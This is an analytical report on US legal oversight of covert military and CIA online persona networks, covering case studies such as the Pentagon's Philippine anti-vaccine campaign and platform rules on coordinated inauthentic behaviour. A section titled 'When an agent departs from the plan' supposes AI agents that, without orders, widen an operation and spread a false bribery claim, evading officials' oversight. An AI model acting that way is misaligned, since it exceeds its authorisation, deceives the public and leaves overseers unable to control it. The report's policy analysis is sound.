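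Congress added such a deadline in December 2022, a few months after the Pentagon had ordered a review of its own online personas. Section 398 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code covers military information support operations, which was then the Pentagon's term for attempts to persuade foreign audiences. The Secretary must notify the same four committees in writing within 48 hours after a new plan takes effect. The notice describes the plan's objectives, intended audience, techniques, personnel, cost, duration and desired outcome. The Secretary must also notify the committees when a plan's scope changes, and an annual report lists every plan with its audience and cost. The section bars the Pentagon from funding clandestine operations "designed to influence" US politics, policies, media or the opinions of US persons.

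The notice is fairly detailed, but it comes after the personas have started posting, so a committee member who thinks the plan is reckless can only try to stop it midway.

A Senate-confirmed official, the Principal Information Operations Advisor, supervises information operations across the Pentagon. Section 397 requires the advisor to issue standards for the "attribution or public acknowledgment, if any", of these operations. Attribution here means the government's own acknowledgment, not an investigator's finding. The words "if any" suggest that Congress expected some operations never to be acknowledged, and the section doesn't require the advisor to publish the standards.

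Recent changes have mostly concerned names and posts. The Department of War's *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations* (2025) restored the older name but treats the two terms as interchangeable in existing statutes, so the duty to notify Congress remains. House Speaker Mike Johnson's *House Republicans Are Rebuilding the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) announced that the House had passed its defence bill for fiscal year 2027 in July. An amendment listed in the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 ISO En Bloc 1* would change the name again, to "Psychological and Cognitive Warfare", in a list of special operations activities. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a new under secretary for cyber, information and networks. Neither proposal would by itself change who approves a persona network or when Congress is told about it.

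### One network, three sponsors

Imagine 500 AI personas posing as residents of a small English-speaking country whose government is considering leasing a harbour to the Chinese navy. They argue online that the lease would bring debt and pollution. The United States wants the lease to fail, and so does a regional ally. Here is how American law would treat the same network under different management:

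| Who runs it | Who approves | Who in Congress is told | When | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | President, by written finding | Intelligence committees, or only the Gang of Eight | Normally before it starts | Nothing, unless it leaks |
| Combatant command | Commander approves the plan; president or Secretary of Defense authorises the operation | Armed Services and Appropriations committees | Within 48 hours after the plan takes effect, then quarterly and yearly | Nothing, unless it leaks |
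| Ally's contractor, working for the CIA | President; the finding must disclose a significant outside role | Intelligence committees, or only the Gang of Eight | Normally before it starts | Nothing, unless it leaks |
| Ally's contractor, working only for the ally | The ally's government | Nobody, under these statutes | No deadline | Depends on the ally's law |

The residents would see identical comments in all four cases. The administration might be able to choose between the first two, and so could decide whether Congress hears in advance and which members hear. It might have good operational reasons to prefer the military, such as a command that already works in the region, but it might also prefer the military because the committees that oversee it would learn of the operation later.

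The most obvious way around the covert-action rules is to let an ally run the operation. Hiring the ally's contractor doesn't avoid the rules, because they extend to activities that others carry out "for or on behalf of" a US agency. But an American official might tell the ally informally that the US would like a particular lease to fall through, and the ally might act on that. This probably isn't an activity of the United States government, so there would be no finding for anyone to inspect.

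Both routes include rules for leaks. The president must have a written plan for responding to the unauthorised disclosure of each type of activity within a covert action, and the Pentagon must promptly tell its committees if one of its clandestine operations becomes public. None of these provisions requires anyone to tell people that they argued with a covert persona.

### When an agent departs from the plan

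These statutes don't mention AI, and their notice rules depend on officials knowing what their operation is doing. Officials might not know this if an AI agent has a goal and some freedom in how to pursue it.

Suppose the combatant command's plan describes public comments beneath local news stories. After two weeks, the agents find that the comments make little difference. Without orders from any official, they start sending private messages to dockworkers and use several personas to tell them that the transport minister took a bribe.

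Section 398 doesn't define "change in scope", so it is unclear whether the committees should be told when an operation moves from public comments to private messages. A sensible reading would compare the operation with the original notice. Since the notice must describe the audience and the techniques, the move would be a change in scope. The Pentagon's lawyers could reply that the notice's wording, "tailored online engagement with residents", already covers private messages. If so, a vaguely worded notice gives agents more freedom and Congress less information.

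The 48-hour deadline also runs from the change itself rather than from its discovery, so it could pass before any official reads the messages.

The CIA would face a stricter rule. The president must consider whether a new undertaking carries a foreseeable risk of serious damage to diplomatic relations, and a false bribery claim against a serving minister clearly does. Notice should normally be given before such an undertaking begins, but here the agent would already have acted. The president could not repair the breach by signing a broader finding, because a finding can't approve past conduct. The agency would probably have to stop the agents and report a significant failure, which would be a reasonable outcome but depends on someone reading the logs.

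Automation also weakens a safeguard based on staff and spending, which used to give a rough idea of an operation's size. The law still relies on both. The military notice describes personnel and cost, and heavy spending is one sign that a covert undertaking is significant enough to report. Three people with a modest computing budget might now run 500 personas that hold thousands of conversations a day, and the operation could look like a pilot project on paper.

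Officials could deal with much of this without a new statute. They could write an agent's limits into the plan (which platforms it may use, whom it may contact, whether it may make factual claims about a named person) and build software that enforces them. Any departure from those limits would then be easy to recognise as a change in scope. Committees could ask for the number of personas and conversations as well as the number of staff. These measures would slow the agents and create more work for the officials who review them, which would remove some of the reason for using agents.

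### Americans in the audience

The 500 personas write in English, so some Americans will read their posts. Emigrants from the country who live in the United States follow news from home, and an American newspaper might quote a persona as a worried resident. This exposure is foreseeable, but the statutes forbid only operations "intended" or "designed" to influence Americans.

On an ordinary reading, foreseeable spread to US persons is lawful. Section 397 supports this reading by requiring the advisor to set up a "rigorous" process for reducing the risk that US persons see material meant only for foreigners. Congress would have little reason to require that process if it had already banned every operation that carried the risk.

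The answer changes if American attention is part of the method. If the plan aims to get a worried resident into a major American newspaper so that Washington will press the harbour's government, the operation is designed to influence US media, even though its final target is foreign. The CIA's reported leaks to overseas outlets come closer to this than comments on a Chinese platform do, since American journalists read the foreign press, but nothing in Reuters' account suggests that American coverage was the purpose.

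AI makes the distinction harder to apply. An officer might tell the agents to maximise shares, without excluding American accounts. If emigrants in New Jersey share more than anyone else, the agents will write more and more for them, even though nobody intended that at the start. "Designed" is arguably slightly more objective than "intended", and a lawyer could argue that a system which keeps adjusting its posts to suit American readers is designed partly for them, whatever the officer had in mind. The argument gets much stronger once a weekly report shows where the shares come from and the officer leaves the instructions unchanged.

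A ban on any American exposure would be impractical because it would stop almost all English-language operations on global platforms. A more workable rule would set a threshold, such as a share of readers in the United States above which the operation must pause. The Pentagon could adopt such a rule under section 397 without asking Congress. However, the platform has the best data on who reads a post, and the Pentagon could hardly ask for that data without revealing the accounts.

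### Nobody sees the whole picture

In October 2017, militants ambushed American special forces in Niger and killed four of them. Senators complained that they had not known what the troops were doing there. *Congressional Oversight of Modern Warfare*, by Hathaway, Kuehne and colleagues, attributes this more to divided briefings than to concealment: the executive branch had briefed different committees on different parts of the mission, and no member could put the parts together.

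Hathaway and colleagues interviewed current and former officials and congressional staff, and concluded that oversight of modern operations exists but is scattered. They blame the annual defence bill, which must pass and which the armed services committees control, as well as limits on committee membership, classification rules and rivalry over jurisdiction. In cyber operations, Congress fixed gaps one at a time by requiring more reports, but sent most of them only to the armed services committees.

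Oversight of the 500 personas would be split in the same way. If the CIA and a combatant command each ran a network in the harbour country, the intelligence committees would hear about one and the defence committees about the other. The two sets of invented residents might even argue with each other. The foreign relations committees receive neither notice, although they would have to deal with the harbour government's anger if the networks were exposed. Some members sit on both the defence and intelligence committees, but classification rules can prevent a member who knows about both networks from telling colleagues.

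The usual defence of this arrangement is that it protects secrecy. The Congressional Research Service explains that the executive branch limits notice to a few leaders to reduce the risk of deliberate or accidental disclosure. The risk is real for a persona network, since one careless remark could expose all 500 accounts and perhaps the people who help run them.

Congress has also argued for deniability. In a 2018 conference report on the defence bill, it complained that the military could in practice take only those actions online that it could carry out openly, and called this "far too narrow to defend national interests". It also blamed an Obama-era directive, which required many agencies to review offensive cyber operations, for years of wasted deliberation. President Trump replaced the directive that year, and the White House then refused to show the new rules to any member of Congress.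 A bipartisan group of House members protested in February 2019. The need to protect an operation doesn't obviously justify hiding the approval procedure.

Secrecy is a good reason to tell few people, but a much weaker reason to divide them by committee. Eight members who hear about both networks are no more likely to leak than two groups of four who each hear about one. Hathaway and colleagues reject a single super-committee, but propose joint briefings on matters that cross committee lines, more members who sit on several committees, limited permission for members to share classified information with each other, and a congressional counterpart to the National Security Council. Joint briefings seem the easiest of these to apply to personas because they require no new body and need not add many people to those already briefed.

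All of these reforms depend on the executive branch reporting what the law requires. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee's proposals from May 2026, would withhold a quarter of the travel budget of the Secretary's office until the Secretary certified that the committees had received the military orders a 2024 law requires. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that some orders were late or missing. The same proposals would repeal, as outdated, a requirement for a briefing on how the Pentagon plans to counter adversaries in the information environment.

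### The Deepfakes Equities Process

Congress mostly hears about decisions after the executive branch has made them. Brookings proposes a Deepfakes Equities Process that would apply while officials are still deciding. It is loosely modeled on existing cybersecurity procedures, the best known of which is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which US agencies decide whether to report a newly found software flaw to the manufacturer or keep it secret for their own use. Agencies have to argue their positions before a decision is made, because an intelligence agency may want to exploit a flaw while another department worries about the hospitals that run the same software.

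Deepfakes present a similar conflict, because a fake that helps one operation can damage public trust that the whole government depends on. Brookings thinks democracies should generally be wary of them for this reason, but expects security officials to have strong incentives to use them anyway. In the harbour example, the State Department might object that exposure would lose the United States more goodwill than the lease is worth. Officials responsible for elections might ask how they could condemn foreign personas at home the following year.

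The proposal would need changes to cover personas. It concerns high-profile targets, so it might never lead to a review of any of the 500 invented residents. A trigger for review based on the size of the network, or on whether agents can act without approval, would work better.

The main practical objection to a review is delay, and the fate of Obama's cyber directive partly supports it. But persona networks take weeks to establish, so a review lasting several days would rarely ruin one. A more serious weakness is that every participant would work for the same president. If the president badly wanted the lease to fail, the State Department's objection could be recorded in a classified memo and ignored. The government could at least publish the procedure without revealing any particular decision, as it did in 2017 with the charter for software flaws.

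### Other governments

In Britain, the Intelligence Services Act 1994 allows a secretary of state to authorise MI6 or GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, to do things abroad that would otherwise be unlawful under British law. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, reviews these authorisations, whereas the American covert-action procedure involves no judge.

Parliament, however, learns less than Congress does. Under a 2013 statute, its Intelligence and Security Committee can generally examine a particular operation only if it has ended and is of significant national interest. These limits do not apply if the prime minister asks for an inquiry or the agencies volunteer the information. The committee has no right to advance notice of a persona network. An authorisation under the 1994 Act protects officials from liability, so they need one only for conduct that might otherwise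 be unlawful. Posting opinions as an invented harbour resident may break no British law, and in that case only internal policy would require a minister's signature.

France has put more emphasis on a published doctrine. In 2021 its armed forces published rules that confine online influence operations to military operations outside France. Less than a year earlier, Facebook had removed fake accounts aimed at Africans that it linked to people associated with the French military. Outsiders can learn from the doctrine where the armed forces say they will operate, but not which operations anyone has approved.

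Russia, China and Iran have no known equivalent of the American notice to legislators, and most of what outsiders know about who gives the orders comes from the United States. A 2021 US intelligence assessment concluded that Vladimir Putin authorised Russia's influence operations around the 2020 American election and that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, authorised Iran's. In 2024, US prosecutors alleged that Sergei Kiriyenko, a senior official in Putin's administration, directed the companies behind Doppelganger. In 2023, US prosecutors charged 34 Chinese police officers with using fake accounts to harass dissidents and spread propaganda. The charges identified the alleged operators and their ministry, but not the official who approved the work.

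These accounts may well be right, but they come from a rival government with an interest in presenting each campaign as centrally ordered. The firms and contractors around Moscow could have started some campaigns themselves and sought approval or payment later.

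## What did exposure change in the US military's online operations?

Congress hears about military persona networks in secret, so the main public check on them is the chance that outsiders will find them. Researchers did so in August 2022, when they described a set of fake accounts that Meta later linked to people associated with the US military. The military had run openly acknowledged websites before the fake accounts, and a new group of websites appeared afterwards. This allows a before-and-after comparison, though it is only one case and much of the record is still classified.

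### The acknowledged websites

*U.S. Influence Operations* (DiResta and Perrino, 2022) traces the history of the Trans-Regional Web Initiative, a group of news sites for foreign readers. US Special Operations Command invited bids for the project in October 2008. General Dynamics Information Technology, a large defence contractor, won the work in 2009 and ran ten sites, which promoted American partners and criticised adversaries such as Russia and Iran. All ten disclosed that the US military sponsored them.

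Central Asia Online, one of the programme's sites, reportedly drew 85,000 unique visitors a month in 2011. But the programme's cost rose to $22 million a year, and Congress's auditors, in a report that leaked to the press, criticised its poor coordination with other agencies. The Durango Herald reported that the House voted 238 to 185 against cutting $19.7 million from the programme. Congress nevertheless cut off its funding in the defence bill for fiscal year 2014.

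The sites mostly survived this. In the memo *Guidance on Geographic Combatant Command Online Influence Activities* (2014), Lumpkin, the Pentagon's acting policy chief, told SOCOM to end the programme but let regional commands keep the sites' names and addresses if they managed and paid for them. Nextgov's *DOD shutters two 'influence' websites covering Africa* (2015) reported that two sites had closed but that General Dynamics still operated others under the commands for the Middle East and Europe. Congress had limited the Pentagon's online messaging to keep the State Department in the lead, but it then moved to loosen those limits so that the military could answer Islamic State, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Gets Go-Ahead to Counter Islamic State Messaging*.

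By early 2017 several sites had new names. Al-Shorfa, for example, had become Al-Mashareq. The "about" pages still named US Central Command (CENTCOM), which covers the Middle East and Central Asia, but the sites' accounts on Instagram, Twitter and Telegram did not obviously disclose the connection. At about the same time, accounts using invented personas, with no disclosure anywhere, began sharing links to some of these sites. DiResta and Perrino had no evidence that the same operators ran the sites and the personas.

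### "Unheard Voice"

Twitter and Meta removed the fake accounts in July and August 2022 and gave data on them to outside researchers. *Unheard Voice* (2022), by Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, describes almost five years of covert campaigns aimed at Central Asia, Iran, Afghanistan and the Arabic-speaking Middle East. The operators gave some of their personas AI-generated faces, but no one has shown that they used AI for anything else. In the Central Asian campaign, the personas posed as administrators of sham news outlets and posted the outlets' material to local groups on Odnoklassniki, a Russian social network.

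The campaigns were poorly concealed. Accounts in three of the four posted almost exclusively in the first second of a minute, which people typing by hand would not do.

Few people engaged with the posts. The average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets, and only 19% of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers. Two videos from the sham Central Asian outlets did attract hundreds of thousands of views, but one of them was about an Uzbek farmer who grew fruit in the desert. The two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data openly declared a link to the US military. This is some evidence against the view that an American message needs to appear local, though the open accounts may have been older or better funded.

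At first, nobody publicly named a sponsor. Twitter listed the United States and Great Britain as the "presumptive countries of origin", and the researchers did not attribute the covert accounts to any organisation. In November, Meta (2022) reported links to "individuals associated with the US military", which does not necessarily mean that the military ordered the work.

The Washington Post reported in September that Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief, had told military commands to review their online influence activities. In AFP's *Is the Pentagon using Twitter for disinformation?* (2022), Pentagon spokesman Pat Ryder confirmed the review but would not say whether the accounts belonged to the military. The natural conclusion was that publicity had caused the review.

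### The vaccine campaign

Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024) cast doubt on that conclusion. In spring 2020 the US military began using fake accounts that posed as Filipinos to disparage the masks, test kits and vaccines that China was supplying to the Philippines. Reuters found at least 300 of these accounts on X, most of them created that summer and centred on a Tagalog slogan meaning "China is the virus". CENTCOM ran its own version for Muslims in Central Asia and the Middle East, claiming that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin.

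At least six senior State Department officials objected to the campaign. In the past their opposition might have stopped it, because the Pentagon needed embassy approval for psychological operations in peacetime. But in 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper had signed a secret order that let commanders bypass the diplomats when targeting China or Russia. A senior officer involved told Reuters, "We weren't looking at this from a public health perspective."

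Nobody knows how much harm the campaign did. Reuters could not determine how many people saw the posts or whether anyone refused a vaccine because of them. Only 2.1 million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated in June 2021, but the campaign may not be the reason, because a controversy over a dengue vaccine had damaged public trust years earlier.

Facebook's staff had easily identified the military's accounts, and its executives complained to the Pentagon in summer 2020. The Pentagon promised to stop the covid propaganda and asked Facebook to leave the accounts up, since many of them were used for counterterrorism. The propaganda continued, and early in 2021 the executives took their complaint to President Biden's new National Security Council, which ordered an end to all anti-vaccine messaging that spring. Some anti-vaccine posts still appeared in April, and other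 deceptive posts about covid continued into the summer.

According to a senior defence official, a company's private complaints led to an internal review in late 2021, well before "Unheard Voice" appeared. The official said the review intensified after the paper was published, which suggests that publicity added pressure.

The official said that the Pentagon had since rescinded parts of Esper's order. Commanders now had to work closely with US diplomats in the target country, and a new policy restricted psychological operations aimed at "broad population messaging". These changes would have made the Philippine campaign much harder to run. But this account comes from one unnamed official speaking in 2024, and a later administration could have relaxed the rules without announcing it.

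The Pentagon's auditors also blamed GDIT, the campaign's main contractor, for "sloppy tradecraft", meaning that it had not hidden the accounts' origin well enough. The obvious remedy for that is to hide the next accounts better. The auditors found that military leaders had too little control over their contractors. Even so, GDIT won a $493 million contract in February 2024 to continue providing clandestine influence services.

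### A request for undetectable people

US Special Operations Command (SOCOM) had already shown interest in more convincing fakes. In October 2022, two months after "Unheard Voice" was published, it added a section on influence operations to its public list of technologies it wanted, according to The Intercept (2023).

The request of October 2024 was much more specific. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Wants to Use AI to Create Deepfake Internet Users* describes a 76-page list in which Joint Special Operations Command asked for online personas that people would recognise as human but that do not exist. Each was to have several facial expressions and photos good enough for a government identity document. The command also wanted "selfie video" with matching backgrounds and sound, so that social media algorithms could not detect the fake. The stated purpose was to gather information from public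 online forums. This is surveillance rather than persuasion, but a persona that can pass for a forum member can also post there.

A wish list invites proposals from companies, so a listed item hasn't necessarily been built, bought or used. SOCOM amended its list in summer 2025, and the additions described in DefenseScoop's *SOCOM adds new advanced AI capabilities to tech wish list* concerned unmanned systems. The Intercept (2025) obtained a separate SOCOM document from that year on tools the command hoped to buy within five to seven years, including machine learning to "suppress dissenting arguments" abroad. RAND's *Acquiring Generative Artificial Intelligence to Improve U.S. Department of Defense Influence Activities* (2025) urged the Pentagon to acquire generative AI quickly for influence work and called its existing efforts ad hoc.

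There is no public evidence that any company delivered the undetectable personas. A classified purchase would leave no public evidence either.

### Seven websites and 67 million views

The US operations that outsiders did find next looked quite different. The Intercept's *These Middle Eastern News Sites Are Actually U.S. Government Propaganda Operations* (2026) identified Al-Fassel and Pishtaz News, two outlets that began publishing in 2023. DiResta (2026), in *Fewer Bots, More Ads*, then followed technical clues from these two and confirmed a network of seven:

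| Site | Languages or audience | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Fassel | Arabic | Iran, the Houthis, Hamas and Gaza |
| Pishtaz News | Farsi | Iran's military, economy and internal repression |
| Entorno Diario (now closed) | Latin America | China's role in the region |
| Kontur Novosti | Russian speakers, including Ukrainians near the front | Criticism of the Kremlin, support for Ukraine |
| GlobalWatch | Several, including Ukrainian, Tagalog and Korean | Security and defence |
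| BlueShift News | English | Space |
| Focus News | Indo-Pacific, several languages | Regional security, economics and China |

The sites' web addresses contain codes numbered one to nine, and DiResta could not identify the second and fifth sites.

Two newer outlets, Al-Fassel and Pishtaz, describe themselves as products of an organisation "publicly funded from the budget of the United States Government". This disclosure doesn't mention CENTCOM or the military, and readers have to click an "about" link at the bottom of the page to find it. Their Instagram accounts had no disclosure. Some older sites in the original family shut down after "Unheard Voice" appeared. The Intercept found from archived pages that those still running, which had named CENTCOM until then, switched to the same vaguer sentence.

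The network's main X accounts collected more than 67 million views. Entorno Diario's Spanish account got over 56 million of them from 227 posts, while its English account posted similar material 135 times and got 2,426 views. Posts from accounts with tiny followings would suddenly reach hundreds of thousands or millions of people, and then the numbers would fall back almost to zero. DiResta infers that somebody was paying for the reach. Only a few dozen outside accounts were sharing links to the sites, so ordinary sharing can't plausibly explain the numbers, but X has no comprehensive public ad archive that could confirm they were paid for. A view may mean only that someone scrolled past an ad.

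Two pieces of evidence tie the seven sites to earlier military work. Four of the sites share a Google Tag Manager container with Al-Mashareq, which had named CENTCOM as its sponsor. A container is a bundle of tracking code that a site's managers control from one account. According to Google's public advertising records, GDIT's verified account was also running advertisements for all seven sites and for CENTCOM Citadel, an openly military publication.

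This is good evidence that the sites shared infrastructure and a contractor. It doesn't prove that CENTCOM ordered the articles or that GDIT edited them, and it doesn't show who in the government approved the work. A contractor can use the same code and advertising account for several clients, so even the shared tag doesn't prove that one command was behind all seven sites. DiResta leaves open the questions of the contract and the chain of approval.

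It is also unclear how many of the network's writers were invented. DiResta catalogued 55 bylines and could not verify 31 of them. Some were probably pseudonyms, such as "Aurora Lane", the name of a journalist in a Hollywood film, and a Chinese transliteration of the name of Garfield the cat. But a real freelancer with no online history would also be impossible to verify, and a real writer in a dangerous country might need a false name. Other bylines belonged to real journalists, including some who had written for Voice of America.

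The best candidate for an AI persona is a presenter who read the headlines in Arabic in an Al-Fassel YouTube video in January 2026. Two specialists told The Intercept that he was probably AI-generated. One noticed that he almost never blinked, and the other saw oddities in his skin, hands and teeth. The video did not disclose US funding, but the channel's main page did, in an "about" section that viewers had to expand.

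Much of what the network published was accurate. DiResta recovered 553 Entorno Diario articles, about 70% of which mentioned China, apparently never favourably. A closer check of 42 articles found one major factual error, a confusion between two criminal groups with similar names. The slant came from the choice of stories and from suggestive connections between events. One article linked two real events, the murder of a woman in Bogotá and a Chinese company's delay in building a hospital, on the grounds that the victim had to go to another hospital further away.

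Some readers were suspicious, but checking the facts didn't help them find the sponsor. On X, 24 people asked Grok, the platform's AI assistant, about Entorno Diario's posts. Its replies assessed the claims one by one, and none that DiResta reviewed identified any of the sites as US-funded. One person who sensed propaganda in Al-Fassel's posts suspected Israel was behind them. Across the whole network, DiResta found only one user who correctly named the US government as the funder.

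In June 2026, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Is Running an AI Propaganda Mill Targeting Latin America* described La Tilde, a site with the same faint disclosure and no bylines. A defence official told the reporters that the site served Special Operations Command South. That command's spokesman replied with the text of the site's "about" page, while US Southern Command, the regional headquarters, denied any association with it. A detection service flagged some articles as wholly or partly AI-written, though such tools make mistakes, and the site's promotional video showed a newspaper with a gibberish headline. This use of AI was much cruder than the undetectable fake people on the wish list.

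### Should a democracy use personas at all?

Ryder defended psychological operations in 2022 as "an aspect of warfare as old as warfare itself". He pointed to the importance of deception in the Second World War and said the military might want to give an adversary false information. Supporters also argue that rivals already use such operations. GAO's *Information Environment* (2022) describes competitors using information to offset American strength in conventional war. Before the Pentagon began its own campaign, Chinese officials had suggested that covid came from a US Army laboratory. An officer who worked on the Pentagon's campaign gave Reuters the more practical reason that the United States had not done a good job of sharing vaccines, so "what was left to us was to throw shade on China's".

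The wartime precedent is a good argument for deceiving enemy commanders but a poor one for deceiving Filipinos, who were citizens of an allied country deciding whether to trust a vaccine. The argument from rivals' conduct assumes that fake personas are an effective response, which is hard to maintain when their tweets averaged 0.49 likes.

Critics think that using fake personas is itself harmful. According to DiResta, the Pentagon worried in 2022 that fake personas could undermine American credibility even when they told the truth. DiResta and Perrino argue that the United States gives up an advantage when it abandons truthful, if selective, persuasion, and helps Russia spread the idea that there is no objective truth. Uren (2022) argues in *The Case Against Covert Western Propaganda* that liberal democracies shouldn't run covert social media campaigns. Daniel Byman of Georgetown University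 told The Intercept that Americans might also become more suspicious of what their own government tells them.

The lost credibility is difficult to measure, and none of these critics puts a number on it. The most concrete evidence comes from an earlier case, in which the CIA used a fake hepatitis vaccination programme in Pakistan as cover in its hunt for Osama bin Laden. Its exposure caused a backlash against an unrelated polio campaign, including attacks on health workers. A fake clinic is a more serious abuse than a fake account, but the case shows that exposure can hurt people who had no part in the operation. Planners should therefore count the risk of discovery against an operation from the start. That risk was high in the military's online vaccine campaign, since Facebook had spotted the accounts within months.

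Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute makes a different objection, that American use of AI personas will embolden other governments. This is plausible for states that haven't started using them, but less persuasive for Russia and China, which were already using AI-generated people in their propaganda.

A person can oppose mass persona networks and still accept some uses of false identities. DiResta and Perrino themselves leave open whether undisclosed accounts might be justified for infiltrating closed terrorist groups, and Chris Meserole of Brookings told The Intercept that any use of deepfakes in targeted operations needs review and oversight. An agent who joins a closed group to watch its members doesn't have to deceive a whole population about what their neighbours think. The evidence against using personas for mass persuasion is much stronger than the evidence against using them for infiltration.

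### What caused the change?

The network DiResta found in 2026 relied on advertisements rather than fake supporters. DiResta says it may show what the new approach looks like, if the review did change the Pentagon's methods, but does not conclude that exposure worked.

The switch has other good explanations. The fake accounts had attracted almost no audience, and advertisements could buy millions of views, so even a commander with no interest in credibility would have had reason to switch. The military may also never have given up personas. DiResta could find the seven websites because they carried disclosures, numbered codes and a traceable advertising account. Well-hidden personas would have none of these, and GDIT's 2024 contract suggests that some clandestine work continued after the review.

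There is better evidence of what ended the vaccine campaign. Facebook complained to the National Security Council, which then ordered the military to stop, and the campaign wound down. Facebook's earlier complaint to the Pentagon had produced little more than a promise. But a new administration that strongly favoured vaccination had taken office between the two complaints, which may also explain the order. Publicity can't have ended the campaign, because Reuters revealed it three years later.

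Exposure also did not make the acknowledged websites more open. Some shut down after "Unheard Voice" came out, and the rest made their disclosures vaguer, for reasons nobody has explained. Emerson Brooking, a former Pentagon adviser, told The Intercept that such sites can continue with little scrutiny because they cost so little relative to the defence budget. He also said that commanders can point to them when asked what they are doing about Iran.

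A count of the military's persona networks before and after 2022 would help show what exposure changed, and the congressional committees may have part of one. But Congress introduced its 48-hour notice rule in December 2022, while the review was still recent. If the number of networks fell, it would be hard to tell whether the publicity, the review or the new law was responsible.

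## Do the rules of platforms and AI companies bind states?

In 2020, Facebook's executives complained to the Pentagon about fake accounts that broke Facebook's rules, and the Pentagon asked them to leave the accounts up. Under its own terms, Facebook could have removed the accounts without the Pentagon's agreement. A government that uses a social platform or a chatbot accepts the same terms as any other user, and the company can cut it off for breaking them. But a company can withdraw only its own service and act only on what it can see in its own systems. A social platform can see accounts and how they behave, while an AI developer can see requests and drafts, sometimes before anything is posted. European law places additional duties on the companies but mostly not on the government sponsoring an operation.

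### How Meta's rule works

Meta's rule on coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB) is based on deception rather than falsehood. *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (Gleicher, 2019), written by the company's then head of cybersecurity policy, explains that most of what manipulation campaigns post isn't provably false and would be acceptable political speech if real people posted it. Meta therefore looks for accounts that hide the organisation behind them, fake their popularity or dodge enforcement.

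Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior*, in the version in force in November 2026, works roughly like this:

1. Nobody may use inauthentic accounts, Pages or groups to deceive Meta or its users about the identity or origin of whoever they represent.
2. The deception becomes CIB if false identities are central to the operation and the operators use adversarial methods to avoid detection or look authentic.
3. CIB becomes "foreign interference" if the operators are in a different country from their audience.

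Marta, the retired nurse invented by a foreign ministry, breaks the first rule as soon as she posts. Her account alone may not amount to CIB, because the policy's introduction describes inauthentic behaviour as the work of a network. If the ministry also invents forty neighbours for her and hides that it runs all the accounts, all three steps apply. None of these steps depends on whether her posts are true, whether AI wrote them or whether her operator works for a state. The policy also covers anyone who merely claims to run such an operation, so a firm can break it by advertising the service.

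Meta has widened the definition by dropping a requirement that the operators "primarily seek to manipulate public debate". The earlier version would not clearly have covered a persona that befriends soldiers to learn where they are housed.

Meta has also removed a category that was useful for judging states. In 2019, Gleicher described foreign campaigns and a government's campaigns against its own citizens as particularly egregious kinds of CIB. He promised the broadest response to both, including removal of the people and organisations responsible and an announcement at the time. A later version of the policy listed "government interference" separately, but the current one lists only the foreign kind. A ministry that used 5,000 personas to deceive its own voters would still be engaged in CIB, but the policy no longer classes this as worse than the same deception by a private campaign. Meta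 now promises to publish its findings on CIB "whenever possible", which is weaker than the 2019 promise.

The one clause that still names governments concerns their official accounts. If a government has imposed a sustained block on social media, its departments and embassies may not deny the use of force in an attack on another state's territory. The clause departs from Meta's usual approach by restricting content and by covering speech under the government's own name.

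Gleicher's *Inauthentic Behavior Report* distinguishes coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB), which serves a strategic goal, from ordinary inauthentic behaviour, which often serves to make money and may bring only a warning or reduced distribution. Influence-for-hire firms fit partly into both of these Meta categories, because the firm wants money while its client wants political results. Meta sensibly treated the Israeli network with several clients as CIB, since otherwise a government could get a milder penalty by hiring a contractor.

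### Labels and advertising archives

X, TikTok and YouTube also prohibit networks of fake accounts, and TikTok and Google, which owns YouTube, have regularly published lists of the influence networks they removed. The platforms differ more in how they treat state media. YouTube began labeling government-funded broadcasters in 2018 and TikTok also labels state-controlled outlets, but X dropped its labels in 2023. Labels help readers who come across RT without knowing who funds it, but they don't help readers who come across Marta, because a platform can label a sponsor only if it knows there is one.

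Labels for AI content have a similar weakness. TikTok and YouTube require uploaders to disclose realistic AI-made video, while X's rules have concentrated on fabricated media that could deceive people and cause harm. Meta may label altered content if it could seriously mislead the public about something important. Honest users will mostly comply with a disclosure rule, but a ministry that has invented a nurse to deceive people won't disclose that she is fake. These rules also mainly cover pictures, sound and video, whereas Marta and Tomas are arguing in writing.

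Advertising leaves outsiders more evidence, because somebody has to pay for it. TikTok has refused paid political ads since 2019. X banned them that year and readmitted them in 2023. Google and Meta have sold them in many countries to advertisers who verify their identity, but both stopped selling them in the EU in autumn 2025, when new EU rules on political advertising took effect. Meta also forbids advertisers from using inauthentic accounts to deceive people about the advertiser's identity or the origin of its content.

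Operators have found ways around these rules. For example, the freelancers in France and Spain drew followers with patriotic ads, so they never had to pay to promote their political posts. Meta said they had spent about $21,400 on its advertising by the time it removed them.

Meta and Google keep searchable archives of the ads they carry. Google's archive shows who the advertiser is, which let DiResta trace the seven American sites to a contractor's account. TikTok's public library mainly covers Europe. X has no comparable archive, so operators who want to advertise without leaving a public record have a good reason to prefer it.

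### Removal without a penalty

Meta tries to remove each network all at once because operators find it harder to recover from that than from losing accounts one at a time. It has reported more than 200 takedowns since 2017, including takedowns of espionage and harassment networks.

Meta itself writes that disruption displaces threats but "rarely eliminates them". Its best example is Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that it first exposed in 2022. Doppelganger went quiet in late January 2026, came back in March with the same methods and a new target, Hungary, which was about to hold an election, and had returned to France and Germany by late May. The people behind it have also started smaller campaigns, including one with 21 accounts and Pages that posed as local news brands and had about 1,300 followers.

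This is a partial success. Meta's systems usually block Doppelganger's ads before anyone sees them, and a campaign that has to keep rebuilding is worse at persuading people. But after four years of exposure, someone in Russia still thinks the campaign is worth paying for. Replacement accounts are also easy to find. Meta removed about 575,000 accounts that had been mass-produced in Pakistan. Most were dormant, probably so that they could age before use. Meta reported that case under fraud, not influence operations, but some of the fake profiles in the French and Spanish network also seem to have come from account farms.

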